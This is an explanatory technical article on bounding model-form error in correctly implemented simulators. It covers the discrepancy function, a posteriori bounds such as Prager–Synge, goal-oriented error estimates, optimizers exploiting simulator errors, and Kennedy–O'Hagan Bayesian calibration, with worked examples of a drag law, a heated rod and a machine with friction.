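# Bounding model-form error in correctly implemented but approximate simulators

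## What is model-form error, and how does it differ from a bug?

A simulator is a computer program that predicts how a physical system will behave, such as how far a car travels before it stops or how hot a turbine blade gets. The program approximately solves a mathematical model of the system, usually a set of differential equations. Engineers use simulators when experiments would be slow, costly or dangerous, and must then decide how far to trust the output.

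A program can have no bugs, solve its equations accurately and still predict the world incorrectly, because the equations are approximations. Model-form error is the difference between reality and the exact solution of the simulator's equations at the best parameter values. It is caused by missing or simplified physics. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) traces it to an inaccurate assumption in the governing equations, such as one about how two processes are coupled.

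Suppose, for example, that the real drag on a ball flying through air is cv², where v is the ball's speed and c is a constant. To get an equation that is easy to solve, the simulator's author made drag proportional to speed, kv, with k = 5c so that the two laws agree at 5 metres per second.

### Four ways for a simulation to be wrong

The ball simulator could have a bug. If the programmer types a plus sign where the drag term needs a minus, the ball speeds up as it flies. It could also have numerical error, the difference between the exact solution of the equations and what the computer returns. The program moves the ball forward in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, the computed path drifts away from the exact solution. There could be a parameter error if somebody measured badly and entered the wrong value of k. Model-form error is the error that remains when the code is right,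 the steps are tiny and k has its best value. It remains here because the simulator assumes that drag grows in proportion to speed, and real drag does not.

Different checks catch different errors. The National Academies' *Overview and Study Charter*, the opening chapter of a 2012 report on the reliability of simulations, distinguishes code verification, which checks whether the program carries out the intended algorithm, from solution verification, which checks how accurately the algorithm solves the equations. Both compare the program with its own equations, whereas validation compares the model with the real world.

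Even the strictest test used in code verification has little to do with physics. In the test Roy describes in *Verification*, the tester invents a solution, usually a non-physical one, and works out what extra term the equations need so that the invented solution satisfies them exactly. The tester then runs the code on finer and finer grids and checks that the error shrinks at the theoretical rate. Roy's example uses a wavy temperature field and grids from 9 by 9 to 129 by 129 points. Halving the spacing should cut the error to a quarter, and on the finer grids it did. A correct program for the linear drag law would pass this kind of test just as well as a correct program for the quadratic one, because its code contains no mistakes for debugging to find.

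Only testing a model against experiments can show that it uses the wrong law. Calibration, which means adjusting the parameters until the output fits the data, does not replace that test. Roy and Oberkampf (2012) point out in *Validation* that calibration produces a modified model whose accuracy must still be assessed against new data.

From here on, we assume that the code is correct and the numerical error is small, though both are hard to establish. The National Academies note that no number of passed tests proves a complex code free of algorithmic errors. The usual estimates of numerical error require very fine grids, which Roy judges that complex applications rarely reach. Established procedures address both problems, but even if they worked perfectly, they would not change the drag law.

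### Truth as model plus discrepancy

The standard way to write model-form error down, given by Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, among others, is

y(x) = f(x, θ) + δ(x)

Here x is the set of conditions, such as a launch speed, y(x) is what really happens under them, and f(x, θ) is the exact solution of the simulator's equations at the best parameter values θ. The remainder δ(x) is the discrepancy function. For the drag force in the example, x is the speed v, the parameter is k = 5c, and δ(v) = cv² − 5cv, which is zero at 5 m/s, negative at lower speeds and positive at higher ones.

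A real prediction contains other errors besides model-form error. Smyl writes the total error as roughly the sum of structural, parametric and numerical parts, and adds that this split is not unique in practice. Comparing the prediction with an experiment reveals only the total error plus measurement noise.

The drag law shows why parameter error and model-form error are hard to separate. A team that took measurements only at 2.5 m/s would set k to 2.5c, a team that took them only at 50 m/s would set it to 50c, and both would find perfect agreement with their data. Each would conclude that the other had the wrong parameter value, when the fault is in the form of the law. Measurements across many speeds would show that no single k fits, but they would not identify the right k, because for any k the discrepancy δ(v) = cv² − kv makes the sum kv + δ(v) match reality exactly. O'Hagan (2016) shows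 in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* that this holds generally. For every parameter value, some discrepancy function reproduces reality perfectly, so even unlimited data leave the parameters undetermined.

Leaving the discrepancy out does not solve this. O'Hagan considers a machine that would turn effort into work at a rate of 0.65 without friction, and fits its output with a straight line that ignores friction. More data make the analyst more certain of a wrong rate. With unlimited data, the fitted rate is 0.565 for efforts between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6.

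If no setting of a simulator's inputs gives perfect predictions, the true setting cannot be defined as the one that predicts perfectly. Kennedy and O'Hagan raised this difficulty in 2001, in a passage quoted in UQ4Covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*. The "best parameter values" could instead mean the values that fit best over some range of conditions. They could also mean the physically true values if the parameter has a meaning outside the model, as the acceleration of gravity does. Li and Xiong (2026) warn in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* that the best-fitting and physically true values may differ.

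Separating parameters from discrepancy therefore requires an assumption about the discrepancy. Li and Xiong require, among other things, that it average to a preset value, zero by default, over chosen regions of the conditions. For the ball, the same data give k = 5c if the discrepancy is assumed to average zero over speeds from 0 to 7.5 m/s, and k = 40c if the range is 0 to 60 m/s. Without such an assumption, the analyst's initial beliefs about the discrepancy can keep influencing the parameter estimates no matter how much data is collected, according to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026).

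This matters little for predictions near the measured conditions, where only the sum of the model and the discrepancy counts, but it matters a great deal when someone uses the simulator under other conditions.

### What a search for the longest throw finds

The ratio of simulated drag to real drag is 5cv/cv², or 5/v. The simulator therefore gives twice the real drag at 2.5 m/s and a tenth of it at 50 m/s.

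A computer can look for the longest throw using an optimizer, a procedure that searches the available options for the one with the highest score, here the distance that the simulator computes. The state of a system is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment; for the ball, these are its position and velocity. A single throw needs only one decision, but a robot arm that corrects its movement throughout the swing needs a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning is a common way to find a policy. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes it as repeatedly choosing actions, observing the outcomes, and making an action more likely if its outcome was favourable.

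We ignore gravity to keep the arithmetic short. For a ball with c divided by its mass equal to 0.01 per metre, we want to find how far it flies before drag slows it to 5 m/s. Under the simulator's law, the ball loses a fixed 0.05 m/s of speed per metre. Under the real law, it loses about 1 percent of its current speed per metre. Fast balls therefore slow down much faster in reality than in the simulator.

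| Launch speed | Distance in the simulator | Real distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 100 m | 69 m |
| 50 m/s | 900 m | 230 m |
| 100 m/s | 1,900 m | 300 m |

A faster throw goes further under either law, so the optimizer gets the direction right but greatly overestimates the benefit of extra speed. Going from 50 to 100 m/s adds 1,000 metres in the simulator and about 70 in reality. If extra speed involves a trade-off, such as a stronger motor, a lighter ball or worse aim, a search inside the simulator will sacrifice far too much for it.

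The simulator is also wrong below 5 m/s, but there it underestimates distance, so a search for the longest throw moves towards speeds where it overestimates distance. This is model exploitation, in which an optimizer chooses behaviour that scores well in the simulator because the simulator is wrong there. The optimizer doesn't have to be clever, since a person trying launch speeds one by one and keeping the best would arrive at the same result. Researchers have recorded real cases of model exploitation.

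### What a bound has to state

If the error cannot be removed, it may be possible to bound it, that is, to show that it is no larger than some amount. "The simulator is accurate to 25 percent" means almost nothing as a bound, because it doesn't specify which quantity is accurate or under what conditions. The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction*, a later chapter of the same 2012 report, finds that simply declaring a model "validated" is not justified. The declaration has to specify the quantity, the accuracy and the range of conditions.

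The quantity of interest is the output that a decision depends on. A bound on the error in one output does not bound the error in another. A simulator may predict the average stress in a component well but the peak stress badly, and peak stress is usually what breaks it. In the ball example, the force at 50 m/s is wrong by a factor of ten, while the distance flown in slowing from 50 to 5 m/s is wrong by a factor of about four.

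A simulator's measured error also depends on the test conditions. Between 4 and 6 m/s, the simulated drag is within 25 percent of the true drag. A laboratory that tested only those speeds could report that figure honestly, but it would not bound the error at 50 m/s. The National Academies give a similar example, a model of falling balls that includes gravity but not air. Tuned on drops of a bowling ball from up to 50 metres, the model predicted the drop from 60 metres well but failed for a basketball and a baseball. Roy and Oberkampf call the conditions in which experimenters have tested a model its validation domain and the conditions in which people use it its application domain, and the two generally do not coincide.

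Anyone who states a bound must also state what the simulator is being compared with. A comparison with reality relies on measurements, which have errors of their own. If the comparison is with a finer model, the bound covers only the difference between the two models.

Finally, bounds differ in whether they hold with certainty or only with some probability. The National Academies give an example of a probabilistic bound, in which the real quantity "will be 5 ± 2 (with probability 0.9)". A bound that holds with certainty is generally wider. In another of their examples, a system has 15 components, each with a failure probability between 0.002 and 0.007, and fails if any one of them does. The worst case over those ranges puts the system's failure probability between 0.03 and 0.10. Adding only the assumption that the component values are independent and spread evenly over their ranges gives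 a 95 percent interval less than a third as wide.

A probability also requires a source of randomness. A bound that holds for 90 percent of launch speeds drawn at random from some range does not necessarily hold with probability 0.9 for a speed that an optimizer picks from that range, because the optimizer does not pick at random.

### Why this matters for proofs of safety

Engineers can now prove, with software that checks every step of the proof, that a controller never lets a simulated vehicle or robot reach a dangerous state. Platzer, whose group builds such software, stresses that the proof is about the model. For example, labeling a model of a bouncing ball "car" and proving it safe again would not make any car safer. The proof makes a real machine safe only to the extent that the model is adequate.

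The model is inaccurate even for balls. The proof assumes that a ball loses no speed when it bounces, and shows that a ball dropped from a given height never rises above that height. Real balls do lose speed, so they fail a check derived from the proof that compares observed motion with the model. The conclusion still happens to hold for them, because a ball that loses speed bounces lower. In general, such a proof applies to a real system only so far as the system matches the model. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) attaches this condition to its own proofs, because any model deviates from the real system to some extent. The same condition applies to proposals to verify AI systems against a model of the world.

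With the drag law, the error can be in the opposite direction. For example, a craft with the same constants as the ball might drift at 5 m/s towards a wall 110 metres ahead, slowed only by the air. In the simulator, it loses 0.05 m/s per metre and stops after 100 metres, so it provably never touches the wall. Under the real law, it loses about 1 percent of its speed per metre and hits the wall at roughly 1.7 m/s.

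## Can the error of a simplified model be computed from a finer one?

Engineers often have a detailed model of a system that they trust but that takes too much computation to solve, and a simpler, less trusted model that they can solve. Oden and Prudhomme (2002), in *Estimation of Modeling Error in Computational Mechanics*, treat the detailed model as the truth and compute how much the simple one differs from it. This captures only part of the model-form error, but it needs no new experiments, and for some equations it gives a guaranteed bound.

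We can do this without solving the detailed model, by putting the simple model's solution into the detailed model's equations and calculating by how much it fails to satisfy them. That amount is the residual. When the ball in the previous section moves at 50 m/s, the linear drag law slows it by 2.5 m/s each second, whereas the quadratic law requires 25 m/s each second. The residual is the difference, 22.5 m/s each second.

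The size of a residual alone does not determine the error in the solution, because a large residual in one place may barely change the answer while a small one elsewhere changes it substantially. Mathematicians have several ways to use residuals to assess the solution's error. When the result is a true upper limit, it is called an a posteriori bound because the analyst computes it from a solution already in hand, rather than from general theory before solving.

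### The Prager–Synge identity

The theory is clearest for systems in equilibrium, such as a solid body whose temperature no longer changes. Let u be the temperature at each point, a the conductivity, which may vary by location, and s the rate at which the body produces heat. The heat flow is −a∇u, which points down the temperature gradient ∇u. In equilibrium, the heat leaving any small region equals the heat produced inside it.

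Let v be an approximate temperature field that is correct wherever the boundary temperature is fixed. A convenient measure of its error is the square root of ∫ a|∇(u − v)|² over the whole body. We call this the energy error, because in elasticity the corresponding integral is twice the stored elastic energy. It measures the overall error in the gradients but gives little information about the error at any single point.

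Prager and Synge published the key result in 1947. They wrote it for elasticity, and Bertrand and Boffi (2019), in *The Prager-Synge theorem in reconstruction based a posteriori error estimation*, review it together with its simpler form for problems like heat flow. Take any heat flow q that balances the source everywhere and respects any insulated boundary, whether or not it is the real flow. Write q* for the real flow, −a∇u. Then

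∫ a|∇(u − v)|² + ∫ (1/a)|q − q*|² = ∫ (1/a)|q + a∇v|²

The first term is the squared energy error, and the second is unknown but cannot be negative. The right-hand side contains only v, q and a, which the analyst has, so dropping the second term leaves a computable upper bound on the error.

The proof starts from q* = −a∇u, which means that q + a∇v equals (q − q*) + a∇(v − u). Squaring this, dividing by a and integrating gives the two terms on the left plus a cross term, 2∫ (q − q*)·∇(v − u). The flows q and q* balance the same source, so their difference has no heat sources or sinks, and v − u is zero wherever the boundary temperature is fixed. Integration by parts then shows that the cross term is zero. The identity is Pythagoras' theorem for functions, with the two unknown errors as the legs and the computable mismatch as the hypotenuse.

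In *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes*, Chouly, Duprez and colleagues (2026) use the identity to bound numerical error. They emphasise that the bound contains no unknown constant and that any balancing flow q gives a valid bound. A poor choice of q only makes the bound larger than necessary. In their 49 computations, many on deliberately damaged meshes, the bound was never below the true error. A common method that needs less computation, which compares the computed gradient with a smoothed version of itself, underestimated the error in every run on a mesh of the unit square.

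The proof does not depend on where v came from, so v could be the output of a coarse mesh or the solution of a model with different physics.

### Plate theory against three-dimensional elasticity

Kirchhoff–Love plate theory, a standard simplification for thin elastic plates, replaces the displacement of every point in the plate with a single function w, the deflection of the plate's middle surface. It assumes that lines perpendicular to that surface do not stretch, and that the stresses acting through the thickness are small enough to set to zero. Neither assumption is exactly true. Repin and Sauter bound the resulting error in *Computable Estimates of the Modeling Error Related to Kirchhoff-Love Plate Model*, taking three-dimensional linear elasticity as the truth.

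They first rebuild a three-dimensional displacement from w, because a function on a flat surface cannot be compared directly with one on a solid. A point at height x₃ above the middle surface moves vertically by w and horizontally by −x₃ times the slope of w. They then add a correction x₃²W to the vertical movement, where W is a function they can adjust. The correction accounts for the way a bending plate stretches slightly in the vertical direction on one side of the middle surface and shrinks on the other.

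Repin and Sauter then choose a stress field. They can't use the stresses of plate theory unchanged, because those include no stress through the thickness to support the load. They therefore add the missing shear stresses, which vary as a parabola through the thickness, are zero on the top and bottom faces, and are sized so that the vertical forces balance at every point.

The rebuilt displacement also implies a stress, through the material's elastic law, and it differs from the chosen one. The bound is

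(energy error)² ≤ (1 + β)(stress mismatch)² + (1 + 1/β) C (unbalanced horizontal force)²

Here β is any positive number, chosen by the analyst to make the total small, and C depends on the stiffness of the material and the outline of the plate. The original theorem requires forces to balance exactly in all three directions, which is hard to arrange numerically. Repin and Sauter require exact balance only in the vertical direction and on the faces, and they add the last term to account for imbalance in the other two directions. If the shear stress is calculated from w in one particular way, the horizontal forces also balance and the last term is zero.

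Repin and Sauter prove that, if w is smooth enough, the squared bound divided by the squared size of the solution shrinks at least in proportion to the plate's thickness. Without this property, the bound could be valid but useless, for example if it stayed at 20 percent for ever thinner plates while the real error went to zero. They give no numerical test, so it remains open how tight the bound is for a plate of ordinary proportions.

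Their paper also omits the squares from the Prager–Synge theorem. That cannot be right, because the theorem relates the sides of a right triangle, and the two legs together are longer than the hypotenuse. The plate bound has its own proof, so this error does not affect it.

### A simplified material coefficient

Many simplifications change only a coefficient in the equation. For example, the properties of soil, bone and composites vary on a very fine scale, and engineers often replace them with smoother or averaged values. Suppose the finer model has conductivity a and solution u, and the simplified model has conductivity a₀ and solution u₀. Weymuth, Sauter and Repin (2018), in *A Posteriori Modelling-Discretization Error Estimate for Elliptic Problems with L^∞-Coefficients*, bound the difference between the two solutions as follows.

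Multiply each model's equation by a test function v, which can be any function that is zero where the temperature is fixed, and integrate by parts. The finer model gives ∫ a∇u·∇v = ∫ sv and the simplified one gives ∫ a₀∇u₀·∇v = ∫ sv. The right-hand sides are the same, so subtracting and rearranging leaves

∫ a∇(u − u₀)·∇v = ∫ (a₀ − a)∇u₀·∇v

Since v can be any test function, choose v = u − u₀. The left-hand side is now the squared energy error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the energy error times the square root of ∫ ((a − a₀)²/a)|∇u₀|². Dividing both sides by the energy error and squaring gives

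∫ a|∇(u − u₀)|² ≤ ∫ ((a − a₀)²/a)|∇u₀|²

The finer solution u does not appear on the right-hand side. The same bound follows from the Prager–Synge identity, because the simplified model also conserves heat, so its flow −a₀∇u₀ balances the source. A wrong coefficient adds to the bound only where the simplified solution has a gradient, so an error in a region that no heat crosses does not increase it.

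As an example, consider a rod of length 1 that produces heat at a unit rate along its whole length. Its temperature is held at 0 at x = 0, and it is insulated at x = 1. All the heat produced beyond a point x must flow past x to reach the cold end, so the conductivity times the temperature slope equals 1 − x. The conductivity is 1.1 in the finer model and 1 in the simplified model. The slope in the simplified model is therefore 1 − x, and the squared bound is 0.1²/1.1 times the integral of (1 − x)² over the rod. The integral is 1/3, so the squared bound is 0.00303 and the bound is 0.055.

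This example can be solved exactly. The slope in the finer model is (1 − x)/1.1, and the true energy error is also 0.055, or 10 percent of the size of the finer solution in the same measure. The bound equals the error here because heat in a rod has only one way out, so both models have the same flow. In a plate or a block, heat can go around a poorly conducting patch, so the flows differ and the bound is usually larger than the error.

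Now suppose that the real rod has conductivity 1.5.

| | Conductivity | Temperature at the insulated end | Energy error of the simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | 1 | 0.500 | – |
| Finer model | 1.1 | 0.455 | 0.055 |
| Real rod | 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.236 |

The simplified model's actual error is 0.236, half the size of the real solution. The computed bound is still 0.055, because the formula contains 1 and 1.1 but not 1.5. It correctly bounds the distance between the two models, but not the simplified model's actual error, because the finer model is also wrong.

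In practice, the computer computes u₀ only approximately. Weymuth and colleagues therefore bound the numerical error separately, using a method related to Prager and Synge's, and add this bound to the one on the model error.

*Combined a posteriori modelling-discretization error estimate for elliptic problems with variable coefficients*, by Repin, Samrowski and Sauter, gives an earlier version of the bound that uses the largest mismatch anywhere in the body. If two materials have conductivities 1 and 2, and the simplified model draws the boundary between them slightly in the wrong place, that bound is about 71 percent of the size of the simplified solution, however thin the misassigned strip is. Weymuth and colleagues average the mismatch over the body instead, so a thin strip adds little to the bound. But their version also requires an upper bound for a constant that limits how sharply the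 simplified solution's gradient can peak.

### Equations without a computable guarantee

All of these bounds depend on the type of equation. The right angle in the Prager–Synge proof comes from linearity, so the argument does not carry over directly to nonlinear problems. *A Priori and A Posteriori Error Identities for Vectorial Problems* (2026) avoids this limitation for problems whose solution minimises a convex energy. It pairs the minimisation with a related maximisation problem that has the same optimal value. Any candidate for the minimisation gives a value at or above that optimum, and any candidate for the maximisation gives one at or below it, so the gap between the two values is a computable measure of error.

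Modelling error is harder to compute for flows that carry heat or chemicals along much faster than these diffuse. *A posteriori analysis for dynamic model adaptation in convection dominated problems* (2016) proves a bound on the error for systems of this kind, but the bound includes the largest gradient of the exact solution. Nobody can calculate that gradient without the exact solution, or even check from the computed solution that it is finite, so engineers can't use the theorem to put a number on the error.

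### Estimating the error in one output

An engineer cannot tell from an energy error of 10 percent how wrong the temperature is at the end of the rod. Goal-oriented methods estimate the error in the quantity of interest directly, by weighting the residual at each place by how much a residual there affects that quantity.

The weights come from a second equation, the adjoint problem. Its solution z, the influence function, gives the change in the quantity of interest Q for each unit of extra heat added at a point. For the temperature at the insulated end of the rod, the finer model gives z = x/1.1. Heat added near the cold end escapes at once and has almost no influence, while heat added at the far end has to travel the whole length. The error in the quantity of interest is

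Q(u) − Q(u₀) = R(u₀; z) + remainder, where R(u₀; z) = ∫ sz − ∫ a∇u₀·∇z

In the rod, the first integral is 0.4545 and the second is 0.5, so R is −0.0455, which is exactly the difference between the two end temperatures. The remainder is zero because both the equation and the quantity are linear.

This calculation used the finer model's influence function, which for a complicated system may take as much computation as the finer solution itself. Using the simplified model's influence function takes less computation. For the rod, that function is z₀ = x, and the estimate becomes −0.05, about 10 percent too large in magnitude. If the finer conductivity were 0.2 instead of 1.1, this method would estimate a difference of 0.4 when the true difference is 2.0. The method omits a term that depends on the error in the solution multiplied by the error in the influence function, so the estimate deteriorates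 quickly as the difference between the two models grows.

For linear elasticity, Oden and Prudhomme can still obtain a guarantee. The omitted term is a product of two errors, and they bound it from above and below using energy bounds like the one for the simplified coefficient. This gives an interval that must contain the error in a quantity such as the average stress on the interface between two materials. They report that the estimated error was typically 1.0 to 1.1 times the true error in composites where a precise finer solution was available. *CAD model simplification error estimation for electrostatics problems* (2016) derives similar two-sided bounds for the effect of simplifying an object's geometry, again for a linear equation and a linear quantity.

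In a nonlinear problem, the remainder contains second and higher derivatives of the equations, evaluated at points between the simplified solution and the unknown finer one. Oden and Prudhomme write the remainder out exactly, then note that analysts may neglect its high-order terms if the errors are "known to be small". But the size of the error is what the analyst is trying to find. Without the remainder, the formula no longer gives a bound, only an estimate that can be too low.

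In *A posteriori control of modeling errors and discretization errors*, Braack and Ern (2003) develop the same approach for nonlinear equations, including those for reacting flows with complex diffusion, and report that it was reliable in their test cases.

### How close the estimates come

Jha and Oden (2022), in *Goal-oriented a-posteriori estimation of model error as an aid to parameter estimation*, report a test with two models of the diffusion of a quantity u on a unit square. In the finer model, the conductivity is 0.25(1 + u²) and the material absorbs u at the rate 10u. The simplified model has a constant conductivity of 0.25 and no absorption. The quantity of interest, the average of u, is 0.336 in the simplified model and 0.116 in the finer one. The true difference (finer minus simplified) is −0.2195.

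Jha and Oden avoid solving the nonlinear model by linearizing it around the simplified solution and solving for the error. Their estimate was −0.2127, about 3 percent short of the true error. This is a good result given that the simplified model's answer was almost three times too high. It probably helped that the absorption term is linear, so only the u² term contributes to the remainder.

They also solved the finer model in full, which gave them the exact influence function. With this function, the formula without its remainder gave −0.2069, nearly 6 percent short. The exact influence function does not remove the remainder, and in this case it made the estimate slightly worse.

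Jha and Oden's second test compares a nonlinear and a linear model of tumour growth. The true difference in the quantity of interest was −0.084, and the estimate was −0.097. They describe the discrepancy as 1.2 percent, which is its size relative to the quantity itself. The estimate overstated the size of the error by about 15 percent.

The remainder can also contain the entire error. *A Note on the Reliability of Goal-Oriented Error Estimates* (Granzow, Bond and colleagues, 2025) shows this for numerical error, which analysts estimate with the same type of formula. The quantity of interest is the integral of |∇u|² over a square with a square hole, which is about 670. On the coarser of two meshes, the true error was 45.9 and the estimate was less than 10⁻⁹. A more accurate adjoint solution did not help. The first-order part of the error is exactly zero for this quantity, so the entire error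 is in the second-order part, which the formula discards.

### Choosing between models automatically

With separate bounds on modelling error and numerical error, a program can decide whether to improve the model or the mesh. The algorithm of Repin and colleagues starts with the crudest coefficient on the coarsest mesh and computes both bounds. If their sum exceeds the tolerance, the program refines the mesh when the modelling bound is less than 0.4 times the numerical one, and otherwise switches to a more detailed coefficient. Repin and colleagues recommend first calculating the part of the modelling bound that takes very little computation. If that part alone exceeds the tolerance, the program moves to a better model without refining the mesh.

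Braack and Ern use their estimates in a similar way and keep the two kinds of error roughly equal. Adjoint methods can also show which parts of a model contribute most to the error in the chosen output, as Smyl notes, so modellers can add detail to those parts.

These procedures only move towards the most detailed model on the list. If that model does not match reality, the program will report a shrinking error as its result approaches the wrong answer.

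### What happens when an optimizer chooses the input

A guaranteed bound of this kind holds for each input separately, so it does not depend on a test distribution. The analyst can recompute it for any input that a search proposes, however unusual.

Suppose the rod produces no heat of its own and a designer wants to mount a heater of unit power as far from the cold end as possible without the temperature going above 1. The simplified model has conductivity 1 everywhere. In the finer model, the conductivity is 1 in the half nearer the cold end and 0.5 in the other half. A search in the simplified model puts the heater at the far end, where that model predicts a temperature of exactly 1, but the finer model gives 1.5. This is model exploitation, and it can be detected from the bound. The bound is zero when the heater is in the first half, because no heat crosses the region where the models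 disagree. It rises as the heater moves into the second half, and at the far end it reaches 0.5, or 41 percent of the size of the finer solution.

Estimates that drop the remainder offer much less protection. A search that exploits the simplified model's errors moves towards inputs where the two models disagree strongly, which is where the neglected terms are largest. The search can also drive the estimated error to zero while the actual error remains large. Suppose a designer wants the end of the original rod, which produces heat along its length, to be at temperature 0.5, and scores each design by the squared distance from that target. In the simplified model, a unit source hits the target exactly. The score is then at its minimum, where small changes in temperature have no first-order effect on it. An influence function calculated there is therefore zero, and so is the estimated error.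 If the finer model has conductivity 0.2, however, its end temperature is 2.5 and its score is 4. Estimating the error in the temperature instead of the score would avoid this particular problem.

Even with a guaranteed bound on the difference between the two models, the simplified model's distance from reality can be as large as that bound plus the finer model's distance from reality. Engineers need experiments to learn anything about the finer model's distance from reality. Some discrepancies between the simplified model and reality do not appear in any existing finer model.

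The two models often share their most important assumptions, because one is derived from the other. Kirchhoff–Love theory and three-dimensional linear elasticity both assume that stress is proportional to strain, however large the load. Doubling the load doubles the deflection in both models and also doubles the bound, so the bound stays the same percentage of the deflection. If it is 5 percent under a person's weight, it is still 5 percent under a load that breaks the plate.

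## Can measurements show how wrong the simulator is where nothing was measured?

Experiments can reveal errors that a simple model and a finer one share. Where someone has measured the real system, subtracting the simulator's output from the measurement gives the simulator's error, apart from measurement noise. But decisions often concern conditions that nobody has measured, and an analyst can't say anything about the error there without a rule that relates it to the error under measured conditions.

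The best-known rule is a statistical one that Kennedy and O'Hagan published in 2001. Their paper, *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, illustrates it with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Siberia. Others have since applied it to spot welding, hydrology and climate prediction.

### Kennedy and O'Hagan's method

The method starts from an equation for each measurement zᵢ, taken under conditions xᵢ:

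zᵢ = ρ f(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

As before, f is the simulator, θ its parameters and δ the discrepancy function. The term εᵢ is measurement noise, and ρ is an unknown scale factor, which we set to 1, as many later users do.

The analyst first chooses a prior for each unknown, which is a probability distribution describing what is plausible before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem then combines the priors with the data to give updated distributions, called posteriors. The prior for θ can be simple, such as equal probability for every value in some range. The discrepancy is a function, so its prior must be a probability distribution over functions. Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process.

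Under a Gaussian process, the values of δ at any finite set of conditions follow a joint normal distribution. The analyst usually sets the mean to zero, which assumes the simulator is as likely to be too low as too high. The parameter σ sets the typical size of the discrepancy, and ℓ sets the distance over which it changes. In a common version, the correlation between δ(x) and δ(x′) is exp(−(x − x′)²/ℓ²), so discrepancies are similar at nearby conditions and unrelated at distant ones.

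The computer next tries many values of θ. For each one, it subtracts the simulator's outputs from the measurements and calculates how likely the differences are under the Gaussian process plus noise. Values of θ with more likely differences get a higher posterior probability, and each value gives its own estimate of δ. If the simulator is too slow to run that many times, a second Gaussian process fitted to a limited number of runs can replace it.

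To predict the real system under new conditions, the computer adds the estimated discrepancy to the simulator's output for each θ and averages the results, weighting each by the posterior probability of its θ. The spread of the results gives an interval for the prediction.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan tested the method in *Learning About Physical Parameters* (2014) on the machine with friction from the first section, and O'Hagan summarises the results in his slides. The real machine turns an effort x into 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x) units of work, but the simulator predicts θx. The true θ is 0.65, the work produced per unit of effort at very small efforts, where friction losses are negligible.

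An analyst who leaves out the discrepancy term and fits a straight line to measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4 gets the following results.

| Measurements | Estimated θ | Standard deviation | Standard deviations from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | – |

A 95 percent interval extends about two standard deviations either side of the estimate, so it excludes the true value in every row. More data only make it narrower. With unlimited data, the analyst would attach no uncertainty to the fitted line's predictions, yet they would still be wrong. The line gives 0.85 at an effort of 1.5, where the machine does 0.91 units of work, and 3.39 at an effort of 6, where it does 3.00.

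In O'Hagan's other example, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools along with it, and the simulator has a slightly wrong cooling law. With 91 measurements from the early part of the heating, the fitted simulator predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 with a standard deviation of 1.6, but the real peak is 12.2. Measurements that extend past the peak bring the prediction to 11.85. They also move the estimated initial heating rate from 10.6 to 12.8, further from the true value of 10, because fitting distorts this parameter to match the part of the curve that the simulator gets wrong.

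Adding a zero-mean Gaussian process to the simple machine makes the posterior for θ much wider, and it no longer tightens around a wrong value as data accumulate. However, O'Hagan reports that it still misses the true value. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, quote the 2014 estimates as 0.535 from 31 measurements and 0.533 from 61, both further from the true value of 0.65 than the straight-line fit.

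This happens because every value of θ has a discrepancy function that makes it fit perfectly (see the first section). If θ is 0.65, the discrepancy has to fall steadily to −0.43 at an effort of 4. If θ is 0.535, the discrepancy stays between 0 and 0.11 over the whole measured range. The two combinations give identical predictions there, so no measurement in that range can distinguish them. The choice between them therefore depends on the prior, and a prior that favours small discrepancies centred on zero also favours 0.535, the wrong value.

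Within the measured range, such as at an effort of 1.5, the corrected prediction is accurate and improves with more data, because it depends only on the sum of the simulator and the discrepancy. At an effort of 6, outside that range, more data between 0 and 4 do not help. O'Hagan describes the prediction there as acceptable but getting worse at larger efforts, with intervals that are wide and "may still not be wide enough".

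### What an informed prior adds

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then used facts about friction to constrain the Gaussian process, requiring the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort, to have zero slope there, and to be decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates rose to 0.641 and 0.638.

Much of the result depends on the zero-slope condition, which makes θ equal to the slope of the real curve at zero effort, 0.65. An engineer can justify this condition by knowing that friction losses vanish at small efforts, but not from the measurements alone. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) concludes from the 2014 study that, in general, the only way to reduce the bias is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand.

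A good estimate of θ does not guarantee good extrapolation. Far from the data, the estimated discrepancy approaches zero and the prediction is just θx. At an effort of 20, the real machine does 6.5 units of work. The correct θ of 0.65 gives 13, while the wrong value of 0.535 gives 10.7, which is closer because it partly accounts for friction. To extrapolate with the correct value, the analyst also has to know how friction behaves at an effort of 20. O'Hagan calls the need for good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the data range "seriously challenging".

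### The interval far from the data

A Gaussian process gives wider intervals further from the data, but how wide they become depends on the prior. The simplest case has one noise-free measurement of the discrepancy, with σ and ℓ fixed.

| Distance from the measurement | Share of the measured discrepancy carried over | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1ℓ | 99% | 0.14σ |
| 0.5ℓ | 78% | 0.63σ |
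| ℓ | 37% | 0.93σ |
| 2ℓ | 2% | 1.00σ |

At a distance of 2ℓ, the measurement has almost no effect, so the estimated discrepancy is close to zero and its standard deviation is close to σ, as they were before the experiment. *Computer experiments and discrepancy* (Chkrebtii, 2018) gives the matrix formula for many measurements. The interval returns to the prior in the same way in that case. For fixed σ and ℓ, its width depends on where the measurements were made and how noisy they were, but not on the measured values.

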